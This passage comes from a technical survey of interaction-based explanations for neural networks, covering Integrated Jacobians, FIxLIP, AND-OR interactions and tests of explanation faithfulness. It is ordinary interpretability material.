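Here $\phi_k$ is the *k*-th coordinate of the embedding and ⊗ is the outer product. BiLRP gives the same result as passing scores for pairs of neurons through the network, but avoids computation proportional to the square of the number of neurons in each layer. Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to check a model that compares scanned pages of historical astronomical tables. A pair of images has too many pixel pairs to display, so *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) sums their scores over pairs of patches.

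InteractionLIME, which Joukovsky and colleagues proposed in 2023, was an early method for captions and images. It masks random patches and words, runs CLIP on the masked inputs, and fits a surrogate with a constant and one weight for each pair of a patch and a word. The surrogate has no terms for single patches, single words, or pairs of words. If removing a patch changes CLIP's score regardless of the caption, the surrogate has to spread that change over the pairs that include the patch.

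### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the house-price subtraction, with the whole image *a* and the whole caption *b* as the two units. A black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$ replace them:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

This is one number for the whole pair. To divide it among patches and words, they rewrite it as an integral of the mixed second derivative, with *x* moving from $r_a$ to *a* and *y* from $r_b$ to *b*. For a general network that would require second derivatives, but a dual encoder's score is $\sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(y)$, where *g* is the image encoder and *h* the text encoder. Since *g* doesn't depend on the caption and *h* doesn't depend on the image,

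$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}=\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}$$

The double integral therefore splits into two single ones. Each is an integrated Jacobian, the average matrix of first derivatives along a straight line from the reference to the input:

$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

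With $J^b$ defined in the same way for the text encoder, the attribution matrix is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

The method works with ReLU layers because it never differentiates an encoder twice. In the house-price example, Integrated Hessians left half of the interaction in the main effects, but this method would give the pair the full 100 if size went into one encoder and location into the other. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP also multiplies two matrices of this kind, but builds them from LRP's rules for each layer.

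The indices *i* and *j* refer to single coordinates, and each patch and token has hundreds of them. Because the entries are additive, Moeller and colleagues sum over the coordinates to get one score for each patch-token pair. Adding the scores for the tokens of "a brown dog" gives a heat map for that phrase. Adding the scores for the patches in a box shows which words matched that part of the picture.

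The entries add up to the four-term difference, which equals the similarity only if the three scores involving a reference are close to zero. If the real pair scored 0.30 and the other three combinations scored 0.20 each, the entries would add up to 0.10.

Moeller and colleagues apply the method to the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder, because going back to the pixels takes a great deal of computation. By that layer, attention has mixed information between positions, so a score for a patch position may partly reflect other patches.

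### What the attributions show about CLIP

Researchers can check the matches on captioned images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. For each object that a caption names, Moeller and colleagues measured the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the object's box. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the median share for OpenAI's CLIP was 72%. InteractionLIME reached 28% on the same model. OpenAI trained CLIP only to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, not to locate objects.

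The share varied widely between classes. In a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, it averaged 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats near the bottom. Object size may explain part of this gap, because attribution that spills over by a patch or two lowers the share far more for a baseball bat than for an elephant.

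After the LAION model trained further on COCO captions with its usual objective, its median share rose from 49% to 71% on the same kind of pictures, so size can't explain the increase. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models generalise poorly outside their training domain and need direct exposure to some kinds of object. The training could also have caused more information to stay at its original position in the hidden layer, which would raise the measured share too.

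For each of three models, they also looked at about 200 failures, in which less than a fifth of the attribution was inside the box. About half of the failures showed scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. If nearly all the bats in a model's training data appear on baseball fields, the model can match "bat" to the field with little increase in its training loss.

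When a caption named two objects in an image, the score between a word and the other word's object was negative in 66% of cases, while the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97%. A test with altered captions supports reading the negative scores as a penalty for mismatches. When the researchers replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one, the attribution between the object's word and its box fell in 95% of 100 hand-checked COCO pairs and in 74% of a larger set of automatically generated captions.

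In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) nevertheless discard negative scores as unreliable. They compare CLIP with a 1999 eye-tracking experiment. Participants who heard "the boy will eat" looked at the cake before it was mentioned, but after "the boy will move" participants looked at several movable objects. Shankar and colleagues used the 18 original pictures and added up the attributions of the words so far. In all four CLIP models they tried, a restrictive verb such as "eat" shifted attribution towards the right object before it was named.

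They computed these scores from the complete sentence, arguing that CLIP's text encoder processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. That is true of each word's hidden representation, but the Jacobian describes the embedding of the whole sentence, so "cake" could still influence the score of "eat". Running the model on "the boy will eat" alone would rule this out.

### FIxLIP: fitting single and pairwise effects

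FIxLIP, by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, uses masks instead of derivatives. It treats patches and text tokens as the units of one value function *v* and looks for a constant, a score for each unit and a score for each pair that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\Big(v(M)-e_0-\sum_{i\in M}e_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}\Big)^2\Big]$$

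The mask *M* keeps each unit with probability *p*, independently of the others. At *p* = 0.5 all masks are equally likely, and the result is Faith-Banzhaf. A larger *p* gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which look more like the pictures and captions CLIP trained on. For "not really bad", the interaction between "not" and "bad" would be 8 + 3*p*, which is 9.5 at *p* = 0.5 and 10.1 at *p* = 0.7. The second value is closer to 11, the interaction when "really" is present.

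Independent masking also requires less computation per score. Since the encoders are separate, FIxLIP can encode *m* masked images and *m* masked captions, then compare every image with every caption. That gives *m*² scores from 2*m* encodings. About 1,450 masked images and as many masked captions yield two million scores, the number used in most of the tests. Drawing image and caption masks together, as the version for Shapley interactions did, gave about 131,000 scores in a similar running time. Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split between image and caption in the way this shortcut requires.

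The *m*² scores carry less information than *m*² independent ones because each masked image appears in *m* of them. The paper proves that the estimate of the fitting error is at worst about as precise as with *m*/2 independent scores, and at best as precise as with *m*². In timing tests on SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder from Google, the shortcut made the model runs more than 20 times faster. The whole procedure sped up less, by a factor of about five, because drawing masks and solving the regression also take time.

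The number of pairs remains a problem. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens make 226 units and 25,425 pairs, of which 196 × 30 = 5,880 are cross-modal, joining a patch to a token. FIxLIP has an option to fit only the cross-modal pairs. By default, it computes first-order scores, keeps the 72 units with the largest absolute scores, and fits the 2,556 pairs among them. This filter can discard a unit whose effects cancel, such as "bad" in "not really bad", which has a Shapley value of 0. ProxySHAP later outperformed FIxLIP's regression on CLIP.

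In one example, the caption mentions a doll hanging between two parking meters. The strongest interaction was between the token "doll" and a patch showing the word "dollar", so CLIP was partly right for the wrong reason. A heat map for the whole caption could also highlight that patch, but it wouldn't show which word was responsible.

Baniecki and colleagues also compared models on grids of four photographs, with captions that name one to four of the objects shown. They measured how much of the cross-modal interaction had the right sign, meaning positive between a word and the photograph of the object it names, and negative between that word and the other photographs.

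| Vision transformer | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| base, 32-pixel patches | 0.81–0.85 | | 0.89–0.90 |
| base, 16-pixel patches | 0.81–0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86–0.88 |
| large, 16-pixel patches | | 0.81–0.85 | 0.80–0.85 |

They conclude that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than they explain CLIP. SigLIP-2 may also be better at telling the four objects apart. The measure can't separate these possibilities, because it depends on both the model and the explanation. SigLIP-2's advantage over the first SigLIP disappears in the large models.

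### Choosing between the two methods

| | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | gradients of both encoders | outputs for masked inputs, plus embeddings for the shortcut |
| Pairs of a patch and a word | yes | yes |
| Pairs within the image or within the caption | no | yes |
| Effects of single units | no | yes |
| What stands in for missing content | one reference image and one reference caption | a baseline for each removed patch or token |

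Pairs of words within the caption matter because the text encoder is not additive. "Hot" and "dog" together shift the caption's embedding towards sausages, which neither word does alone. With the picture fixed, FIxLIP can record this as an interaction between the two words. Integrated Jacobians divide the effect between "hot" and "dog" according to the derivatives along the integration path. The full effect involves both words and the image patch showing the sausage, and neither method can score three units together.

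Integrated Jacobians also work on two captions or two images, using the same encoder for both. They then give interactions between features in different inputs, but still not between features in the same input.

The methods depend on their references in different ways. Integrated Jacobians, like Integrated Hessians, use only points on the straight lines from the references to the inputs. FIxLIP's results depend on how CLIP responds to partly masked inputs, and raising *p* only makes the masking lighter.

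Different tests favour different methods. In tests that remove patches and words together, FIxLIP predicts the change in similarity much better than Integrated Jacobians. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the single effects and within-modality pairs that Integrated Jacobians leave out. In tests by Moeller and colleagues that removed only patches, Integrated Jacobians did better than all four alternatives, but FIxLIP was not among them.

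On the four-photograph grids with all four objects named, Integrated Jacobians scored 0.92 and FIxLIP at most 0.86. In their later paper on meta-attributions, Baniecki and colleagues repeated the comparison on MetaCLIP-2, a much larger model, where Integrated Jacobians scored 0.86 and FIxLIP 0.75. Someone who has the model's weights and only wants to know which region a word matched therefore has good reason to choose Integrated Jacobians.

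For ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues used CLIP's contrastive loss as the score instead of the image-caption similarity. This loss measures how well the model picks out the right caption among those of other pictures. With this score, a patch and a word that fit all the pictures equally well may show little interaction, even if they raise the similarity.

### When image and text share one network

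Models that answer questions about a picture usually process patches and words together in one network. Attention lets a patch's representation depend on the question, or a word's on the picture, so the mixed derivative no longer splits into a product. The *m*² shortcut also fails, because the part of the model that combines image and text must run on all *m*² combinations, even if a separate image encoder lets the model reuse each encoded image.

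Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, use masking to estimate an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a question token. The number of model calls grows with the number of pairs times the number of sampled contexts, which is 62,720 for 49 patches, ten tokens and 128 contexts. On a laptop, one explanation with 128 contexts took 70 seconds. Wang and Wang call the result a Shapley interaction, but the algorithm as printed draws all masks with equal probability, which estimates the Banzhaf interaction index. They also mention sampling by mask size, which could restore the Shapley weights.

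In one example, the question "Are both dogs white?" accompanies a picture of a brown dog and a white one. ViLT, which processes image patches and words in a single transformer, correctly answers "no". The brown dog interacts positively with the question and the white dog negatively, which makes sense if the score is the logit for "no".

Another question asks for the colour of the top of a bottle in a refrigerator. The model's answer is "orange", but the correct answer is "white". The question interacts positively with colourful objects lower down, and Wang and Wang attribute the error to these interactions. However, their paper describes the score as the logit of the predicted answer and then defines it using the correct answer. Their explanation holds only if the score was the logit for "orange". If it was the logit for "white", the same interactions would have pushed the model towards the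 correct answer.

They summarise each case by the positive share of the total interaction strength, and treat a share above one half as a sign that image and text work together. In their ten examples, this share lies between 0.41 and 0.62. Sampling noise adds both positive and negative values, which pulls the share towards one half and makes small departures from one half hard to interpret.

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a generative model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. Given the prompt "What is shown in this image?", the model generated "A dog playing with a basketball." SHAP gave high scores to patches of both the dog and the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between dog patches and ball patches, and negative ones between different parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy, and the positive ones as a sign that the model recognises the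 dog and the ball as part of one activity.

SPEX's score gives this reading some support. It averages log-probabilities over the answer's tokens, so if the dog patches affected only the word "dog" and the ball patches only "basketball", their effects would be additive and the interaction would be zero. Scoring "playing" alone would test more directly whether the model had recognised the activity. The masks covered only image patches, so this case doesn't show how the picture interacts with the question. The example is also a single picture, reported without interaction values.

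Models that reason in writing before they answer add another difficulty. Suppose the model has written that an officer is wearing a cap with a badge. If the written text stays fixed while a method masks the cap, later words can still draw on that description, and the cap looks unimportant. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this with VTRACE, which they tested on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. It estimates from the attention layers how much each token contributes directly to each later token, and collects these numbers in a matrix *W*. It then adds up the contributions along every path through the intermediate words:

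$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* sets the weight of longer paths. In one example with an officer's cap, direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all the paths raised it to 2nd.

VTRACE outputs one score per input token, so it doesn't show which image patches interact with which words. It does divide credit between the whole image and the whole prompt using their Shapley values, which it computes by scoring the response with both present, with each one masked, and with both masked. The interaction between image and prompt could be calculated from the same four scores without further model calls. It equals the score with both present, minus the two scores with one masked, plus the score with both masked. Yuan and colleagues use the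 four scores only to rescale the image tokens against the text tokens, and the Shapley values they use for this split the interaction equally between image and prompt.

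## Whether a few interactions account for a model's output

SPEX and ProxySPEX work only if a short list of interactions reproduces most of a model's scores. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that a well-trained network's behaviour on one input reduces to a small set of AND and OR patterns among the input units, and that the network uses these patterns as its basic steps of inference. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument.

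### AND and OR interactions

An AND interaction adds its weight to the score when a mask keeps every unit in a set. An OR interaction adds its weight when the mask keeps at least one of them. For a mask *M*, the explanation predicts

$$h(M)=b+\sum_{S\subseteq M}I^{\text{and}}_S+\sum_{S\cap M\neq\emptyset}I^{\text{or}}_S$$

where *b* is a constant. With AND interactions alone, the weights are the Möbius coefficients.

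OR interactions are useful when any one of several input units has the same effect as all of them together. Suppose a network adds 1 to the score for "sky" if any of three blue patches is present. Expressing this with AND terms takes seven terms: three single effects of +1, three pairs of −1 and a triple of +1. With ten such patches, it would take 1,023. An OR interaction expresses either case in a single term.

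Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, proved that each type is the only correct measure of its own kind of relationship. But one must first divide the model's score between the two types, and many divisions are possible. In the procedure that *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) describes, each type starts with half of every score, and an adjustable amount *γ* then moves from one to the other:

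$$u^{\text{and}}(M)=\tfrac12v(M)+\gamma_M,\qquad u^{\text{or}}(M)=\tfrac12v(M)-\gamma_M$$

The AND weights are the Möbius coefficients of the first part. The OR weights come from the same alternating sum over the complementary masks of the second part, with the sign reversed:

$$I^{\text{or}}_T=-\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,u^{\text{or}}(N\setminus L)$$

An optimiser chooses *γ* for every mask to minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values. As in LASSO, this tends to set many weights to zero. Zhang and colleagues also let the explanation miss each score by up to 2% of the average difference in score between the intact input and the fully masked one.

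For "not really bad", the absolute values of the Möbius coefficients add up to 18. The smallest possible sum with both types is 16, and several sets of weights give this sum. The table shows two of them.

| Term | AND only | AND-OR, version 1 | AND-OR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| bad | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| not OR bad | | −1 | −4 |
| not AND bad | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| really AND bad | −2 | −2 | −2 |
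| not AND really AND bad | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 18 | 16 | 16 |

All three columns reproduce the eight scores exactly, but "not" has no individual effect in version 1 and a positive one in version 2. The optimisation does not favour either version.

### Ten units and a hundred interactions

Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers, language models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds. For each photograph, they divided an early layer of the network into a 5 by 5 grid and used the ten most active blocks as units. The other 15 blocks always stayed visible. For text, they selected ten words or phrases by hand. With only ten units, they could run all 1,024 masks and compute 2,048 weights, half for AND interactions and half for OR interactions.

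Only a few weights were large. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models and hardly changed with model size. An explanation using only the 100 largest weights and a constant reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.997.

The exact match with all the weights is not evidence for the claim, because any 1,024 numbers, even random ones, have an exact Möbius representation. The small number of weights needed does require an explanation. The 100 largest Fourier coefficients would capture about 43% of the variance even if the scores were independent random numbers, but the networks are clearly far from random by this measure.

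An untrained network would be a more demanding baseline. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks with random weights are already weakly biased toward simple functions on binary inputs. The strength of this bias depends on the activation function and the starting weights. In one ReLU setting, constant functions accounted for more than 80% of the variance. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise found that common architectures are biased toward slowly varying functions before any gradient descent.

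Some of the sparsity may therefore come from the architecture, although the group attributes it to the task. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many salient interactions an untrained network has. They did follow an image classifier through training, and found that medium- and high-order interactions weakened at first while low-order ones grew stronger. Training therefore changes the interactions, but this result doesn't show whether it reduces their number.

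The group raised a similar objection itself in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, where Li and Zhang (2023) considered whether the weights are "just a mathematical transformation" with no further meaning. They argued that meaningless weights would not recur across inputs and networks. When they trained two networks for the same task, between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the strongest recurred most often. Randomly drawn sets overlapped by less than 5%.

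They also found that interactions recurred less often after training on wrong labels or noisy inputs. When colour alone was enough to tell birds from backgrounds, effects of single image patches mostly replaced interactions between patches. The interaction weights therefore reflect what a network has learned. But two networks that give similar scores to the same masked inputs will have similar coefficients in any representation, so recurrence doesn't show that AND and OR are the right terms for describing the networks.

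The August 2026 paper measured how often interactions recur across inputs, using a dictionary of the 100 most common salient interactions. The dictionary covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in 50 photographs of people wearing glasses (CelebA) and 68.7% of those in 100 motorbike point clouds (ShapeNet). Each input had nine units, such as the nose or the front wheel. Nine units give only 90 AND and OR interactions of order one or two, so a dictionary of 100 could hold them all. Coverage could therefore be high because single units and pairs matter in most inputs. A comparison with a dictionary of only those 90 interactions would help test this.

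High-order interactions, which involve more input units, recurred less often across networks than low-order ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a classifier on separate halves of a dataset, and counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both copies with the same sign. Weighted by strength, over 70% of first-order interactions passed this test, compared with about 33% of sixth-order interactions. Medium- and high-order interactions also grew when the network began to overfit. However, two networks are more likely to agree on single units by chance, because ten units form only 10 single-unit sets but 210 sets of six.

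The main limitation is the small number of units. In a 300-word prompt, the method masks ten phrases and leaves everything else in place, so the weights describe only how those ten phrases interact when the rest of the prompt is fixed. Even if a few interactions account for the output with ten units, a few may not be enough with 300.

### The monotonicity and smoothness conditions

The group also has a theorem about when interactions must be few. Let $\bar v^{(k)}$ be the average score over all masks that keep exactly *k* of the *n* units. Zhang and colleagues assume two things about these averages. Monotonicity means that the average rises as more units become visible. Smoothness means that it does so without sudden changes in slope:

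$$\big|\bar v^{(k+2)}-2\bar v^{(k+1)}+\bar v^{(k)}\big|\le\frac{C}{n}$$

where *C* is a constant. They then derive an upper limit on the number of salient interactions,

$$U=\frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, *ε* is the strength above which an interaction counts as salient, and *M* is the smallest total strength that can reproduce the averages when the interactions of each order are added up. *η* is the share of the interactions' strength left after positive and negative interactions of the same order cancel.

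If the score rises gradually from 0 to 1, *M* might be 1. With *ε* = 0.02, at most 50 interactions can then be salient if there is no cancellation, 133 if *η* = 0.376 (the average for the language models), and 500 if *η* = 0.1.

The two conditions do not guarantee sparsity by themselves, because they constrain only the averages. If we start with a function that satisfies both, add random noise to the score of every mask, and subtract the average noise among masks of the same size, the averages do not change, but most interactions now have a sizeable weight. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because *η* becomes small, which raises the limit. The result therefore depends heavily on *η*, which Zhang and colleagues measured but did not derive. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers.

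An earlier theorem in Ren, Gao and colleagues' *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023) assumed that there are no interactions above a certain order, that the average score rises with the number of visible units, and that this score doesn't collapse when many units are missing. They checked the second assumption on 1,000 passages with three language models, using ten words per passage, and between 85% and 90% of the passages satisfied it. The models had 29 to 51 salient interactions on average, compared with theoretical limits of 184 to 293.

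Passages that failed the monotonicity condition had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible. Sparsity therefore does not require monotonicity. Ren, Gao and colleagues also list functions whose interactions are not sparse, such as random noise, the sine of a sum, and tasks of determining whether a count is odd or even.

### How the basis changes the count

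The number of terms a function needs depends on the basis used to write it. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that an AND over *d* units is one Möbius term but needs all 2^*d* Fourier coefficients. The reverse holds for parity. The table gives the number of nonzero terms, including the constant, for functions of three units.

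| Function | Möbius terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all three units are present | 1 | 8 |
| 1 if at least one is present | 7 | 8 |
| +1 or −1, depending on whether the number present is even | 8 | 1 |
| a score that starts at 1 and doubles with each unit present | 8 | 8 |

The function in the last row is multiplicative. In *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, Katar (2026) uses such functions to show that a simple structure need not be sparse. Every Möbius coefficient of the doubling function equals 1, so no short list of them can represent the others. Taking the logarithm of the score makes the function additive, with an equal term for each unit.

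Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation and describe their method as projecting the network's inference onto them. This is a weaker claim than that the network works by detecting these patterns. A short list of AND-OR interactions compactly describes how the score changes when parts of the input are masked, but not the computation inside the network, which research on circuits tries to identify.

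Katar, who works outside the group, also computed all 4,096 scores for each of 24 twelve-word sentences with six language models. Interactions of order three and higher accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance in the Fourier representation, so the best explanation using only single words and pairs would have an R² of about 0.73 to 0.86. A short list of interactions may be enough for such sentences, but it has to include sets of three or more words.

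### Shared interactions, fine-tuning and prompt wording

Three studies from 2026 use AND-OR interactions to compare language models or prompts. In one of them, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues gave pairs of models the same prompt and explained the same next token through interactions among ten randomly selected content words. The two models shared 2 to 22 interactions per prompt, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. The shared interactions were stronger and involved fewer words.

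They also calculated that shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. Older models such as BERT-large had less in common with the others. But the calculation adds up the unshared interactions before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative ones cancel. If the shared interactions add up to 3 and the unshared ones are +10 and −9, the shared portion is 75%, even though the unshared interactions are much stronger in total. The +10 and −9 also cancel only when the prompt is intact, because a mask can remove the +10 and leave the −9.

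Lou and colleagues interpret the unshared interactions as mostly noise. If they are right, most of the salient interactions in a typical explanation are also noise, which weakens the case for treating each one as a basic step of inference.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while fine-tuning models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as labelling emotions. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning mainly removed high-order interactions whose effects cancelled, and the models gained few reliable new ones. After that, new high-order interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss widened. The researchers suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The loss gap already reveals overfitting with much less computation, so interactions would have to reveal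 it earlier or more reliably to be worth computing.

The third study is harder to reconcile with the group's claim. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice prompts with trivial changes, such as "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When the change altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most salient interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

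Qin and colleagues conclude that the models are less stable internally than their answers suggest. Models were less sensitive when they were larger, instruction-tuned or given worked examples in the prompt, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable.

The explanation may also be unstable. If each score shifts independently by about 0.1, a Möbius coefficient of order five shifts by about 0.57. This would make high-order interactions the least stable, as Qin and colleagues found. A small change in the scores can also change the optimisation's split between AND and OR. Repeating the comparison with Fourier coefficients, which are less sensitive to such shifts, would help separate instability in the model from instability in the method.

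### Evidence from longer inputs

The Fourier results of Butler and colleagues are not limited to ten units. ProxySPEX needed only about 200 coefficients for inputs of 60 to 512 units. A set of 200 terms out of at least 2^60 possible ones is far sparser than 100 out of 2,048.

However, those 200 coefficients only match the accuracy of the boosted trees, which reproduce just part of the model's behaviour. SPEX, which also relies on a short list, left about half of the variation unexplained on the longest reading questions. The remaining variation could come from thousands of small interactions or from a few large ones that SPEX missed, and R² can't distinguish between these. More model calls sometimes raise R². To measure nesting, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 reviews and 20 image-caption pairs until R² exceeded 0.9, so at least those inputs have sparse explanations.

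Together, the two lines of evidence support the modest claim that a short list of interactions often reproduces most of a model's response to masking, and almost all of it when there are only ten units. For long inputs, the accuracy varies with the task and has to be measured each time.

### What happens to the estimators without sparsity

If no short list of interactions accounts for the model's output on an input, SPEX fails first, because its bins fill up with large coefficients. When there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of having a bin to itself. With 1,000, that chance falls to 2% in any one grouping, and to about 6% in at least one of the three. ProxySPEX would still return a list, but one that predicts the model's output on new masks badly.

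Erginbas and colleagues found an algorithm that computes Möbius coefficients using a number of model calls proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients, and proved that no method can do much better. A model with many nonzero interactions therefore requires many calls, even with a better search algorithm. Their algorithm also assumes that all other coefficients are exactly zero, which is unlikely for a neural network.

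Estimators that average over masks, such as SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, remain valid for a function with any number of interactions, and one can still test a particular pair of words by sampling contexts. But if the interactions aren't sparse, no short explanation can account for the whole output. The score for a pair would be one of very many contributions, and a user would need to know that before acting on it.

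Some functions that a short list of interactions can't describe have another structure that an estimator could use. A tensor train stores the table of scores as a chain of small arrays, one for each unit, and can represent the doubling function compactly even though all its Möbius coefficients are equal. Katar found that the tables for the six language models needed arrays of moderate size, and that the arrays were smaller when the chain followed the sentence's word order than when the order was random.

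## Testing an interaction explanation

The true interactions of a trained network with hundreds of input units are unknown, so researchers test explanations indirectly. The most conclusive tests use functions that researchers built with known interactions. Comparing an explanation with the model's scores on masked inputs is less conclusive but works on real models. Comparisons with human annotations reveal less about the model, and user studies measure only whether an explanation helps users.

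### Functions with planted interactions

The remove-and-retrain benchmark began as a test of first-order attributions. It deletes the highest-scoring features from every example, retrains the model and records how much performance drops. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, the drop can't be due to unfamiliar inputs.

Janizek and colleagues adapted the benchmark to pairs for Integrated Hessians. Deleting both members of a pair from the input doesn't work, as they show with the function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃*x*₄. Its only interaction is between *x*₃ and *x*₄. If all four inputs are 1, setting that pair to zero lowers the output by 0.1, while setting *x*₁ and *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 2. They therefore removed interactions from the labels instead:

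1. They drew ten independent, normally distributed features and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs.
2. The label was a weighted sum of one term per chosen pair, such as the product or the maximum of the two features.
3. They trained a network that explained over 99% of the label's variance, and each method ranked the pairs.
4. They multiplied the top-ranked pair's term in the label by random noise, retrained the network five times and measured the error. They then did the same with the next pair.

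A method that finds the largest interactions first makes the error rise fastest. Integrated Hessians did better than every other method except sampled Shapley interactions, which did equally well. (The paper's main text says that Integrated Hessians won on all five types of term, but its appendix reports the tie.)

Of the five types of term, only the product is a pure interaction. The other four also contain single-feature effects. For example, the maximum of two features equals half their sum plus half their absolute difference. The half-sum is purely additive and accounts for 73% of the term's variance. Adding noise to the whole term therefore destroys mostly single-feature effects, which the design was meant to keep separate from interactions. The planted pairs also describe how the label was computed, and a network can reproduce the label without computing it the same way.

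The choice of test functions can favour one method. Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on functions of 40 inputs. One function contains two terms, each of which switches on only when all 20 inputs in a particular set are present. They measured the chance that a pair of inputs that interacts ranks above a pair that doesn't. ArchDetect scored 1.0 and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The 0.50 probably comes from sampling too few contexts, because the exact index would rank the pairs perfectly. It would give 2/19 to a pair in one of the sets, 4/19 to a pair in both and 0 to all other pairs. Tsang and colleagues instead attribute the result to the other methods not being designed for such interactions.

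Sometimes an interaction explanation can be checked against outside data. Janizek and colleagues explained a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, and found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. Separate data confirmed it (*p* = 0.0002). A match like this supports the network and the explanation together, but a mismatch would not show which of them was wrong.

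### Predicting the scores of unseen masks

R² measures how well an explanation predicts the model's scores on new random masks, such as the 10,000 per input that Kang and colleagues used for SPEX. This test doesn't require a known correct explanation, and it works on real models with long inputs.

However, an explanation can have a high R² and still be badly wrong about the unmasked input. Suppose each word of a 20-word review adds 0.1 to the score, and the model adds another 5 when all 20 words are present, so the intact review scores 7. An additive explanation that misses the extra 5 is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 masks, so its R² is 0.9995, but it predicts a score of 2 for the review being explained. With 100 units, fewer than two random masks in 10¹⁷ keep 90 units or more, so a test on 10,000 masks will almost certainly contain nothing close to the original. Checking the intact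 input and every input with one unit missing would take only 101 model calls.

R² also favours methods fitted to the kind of masks used in the test. Baniecki and colleagues fitted versions of FIxLIP to masks that keep 30%, 50% or 70% of the units on average. Heat-map scores aren't on the model's scale, so to include heat maps they compared the order of the predicted and real scores. The best version of FIxLIP depended on how heavily the test masked the inputs. Methods based on gradients or attention, which weren't fitted to any masks, reached rank correlations of only about 0.5. A fairer comparison would use masks that favour none of the methods, such as masks that remove whole objects or passages.

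### Removing and restoring units

Removal tests use a few masks selected by the explanation. Kang and colleagues used each explanation to choose the *r* units whose removal should change the score most, removed them, and divided the actual change by the score for the intact input. On reading questions with 32 to 63 units, SPEX beat all other methods, but on reviews of that length it did about as well as methods that list all pairs. SPEX learns to predict scores over all masks, which gives it an advantage on R² but not on this measure.

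Insertion and deletion curves repeat the test for every number of units. For a first-order attribution, the evaluator adds units from the highest score to the lowest while tracking the model's output, then repeats this in the opposite order. The result is the area between the two curves, which is about zero for a random order.

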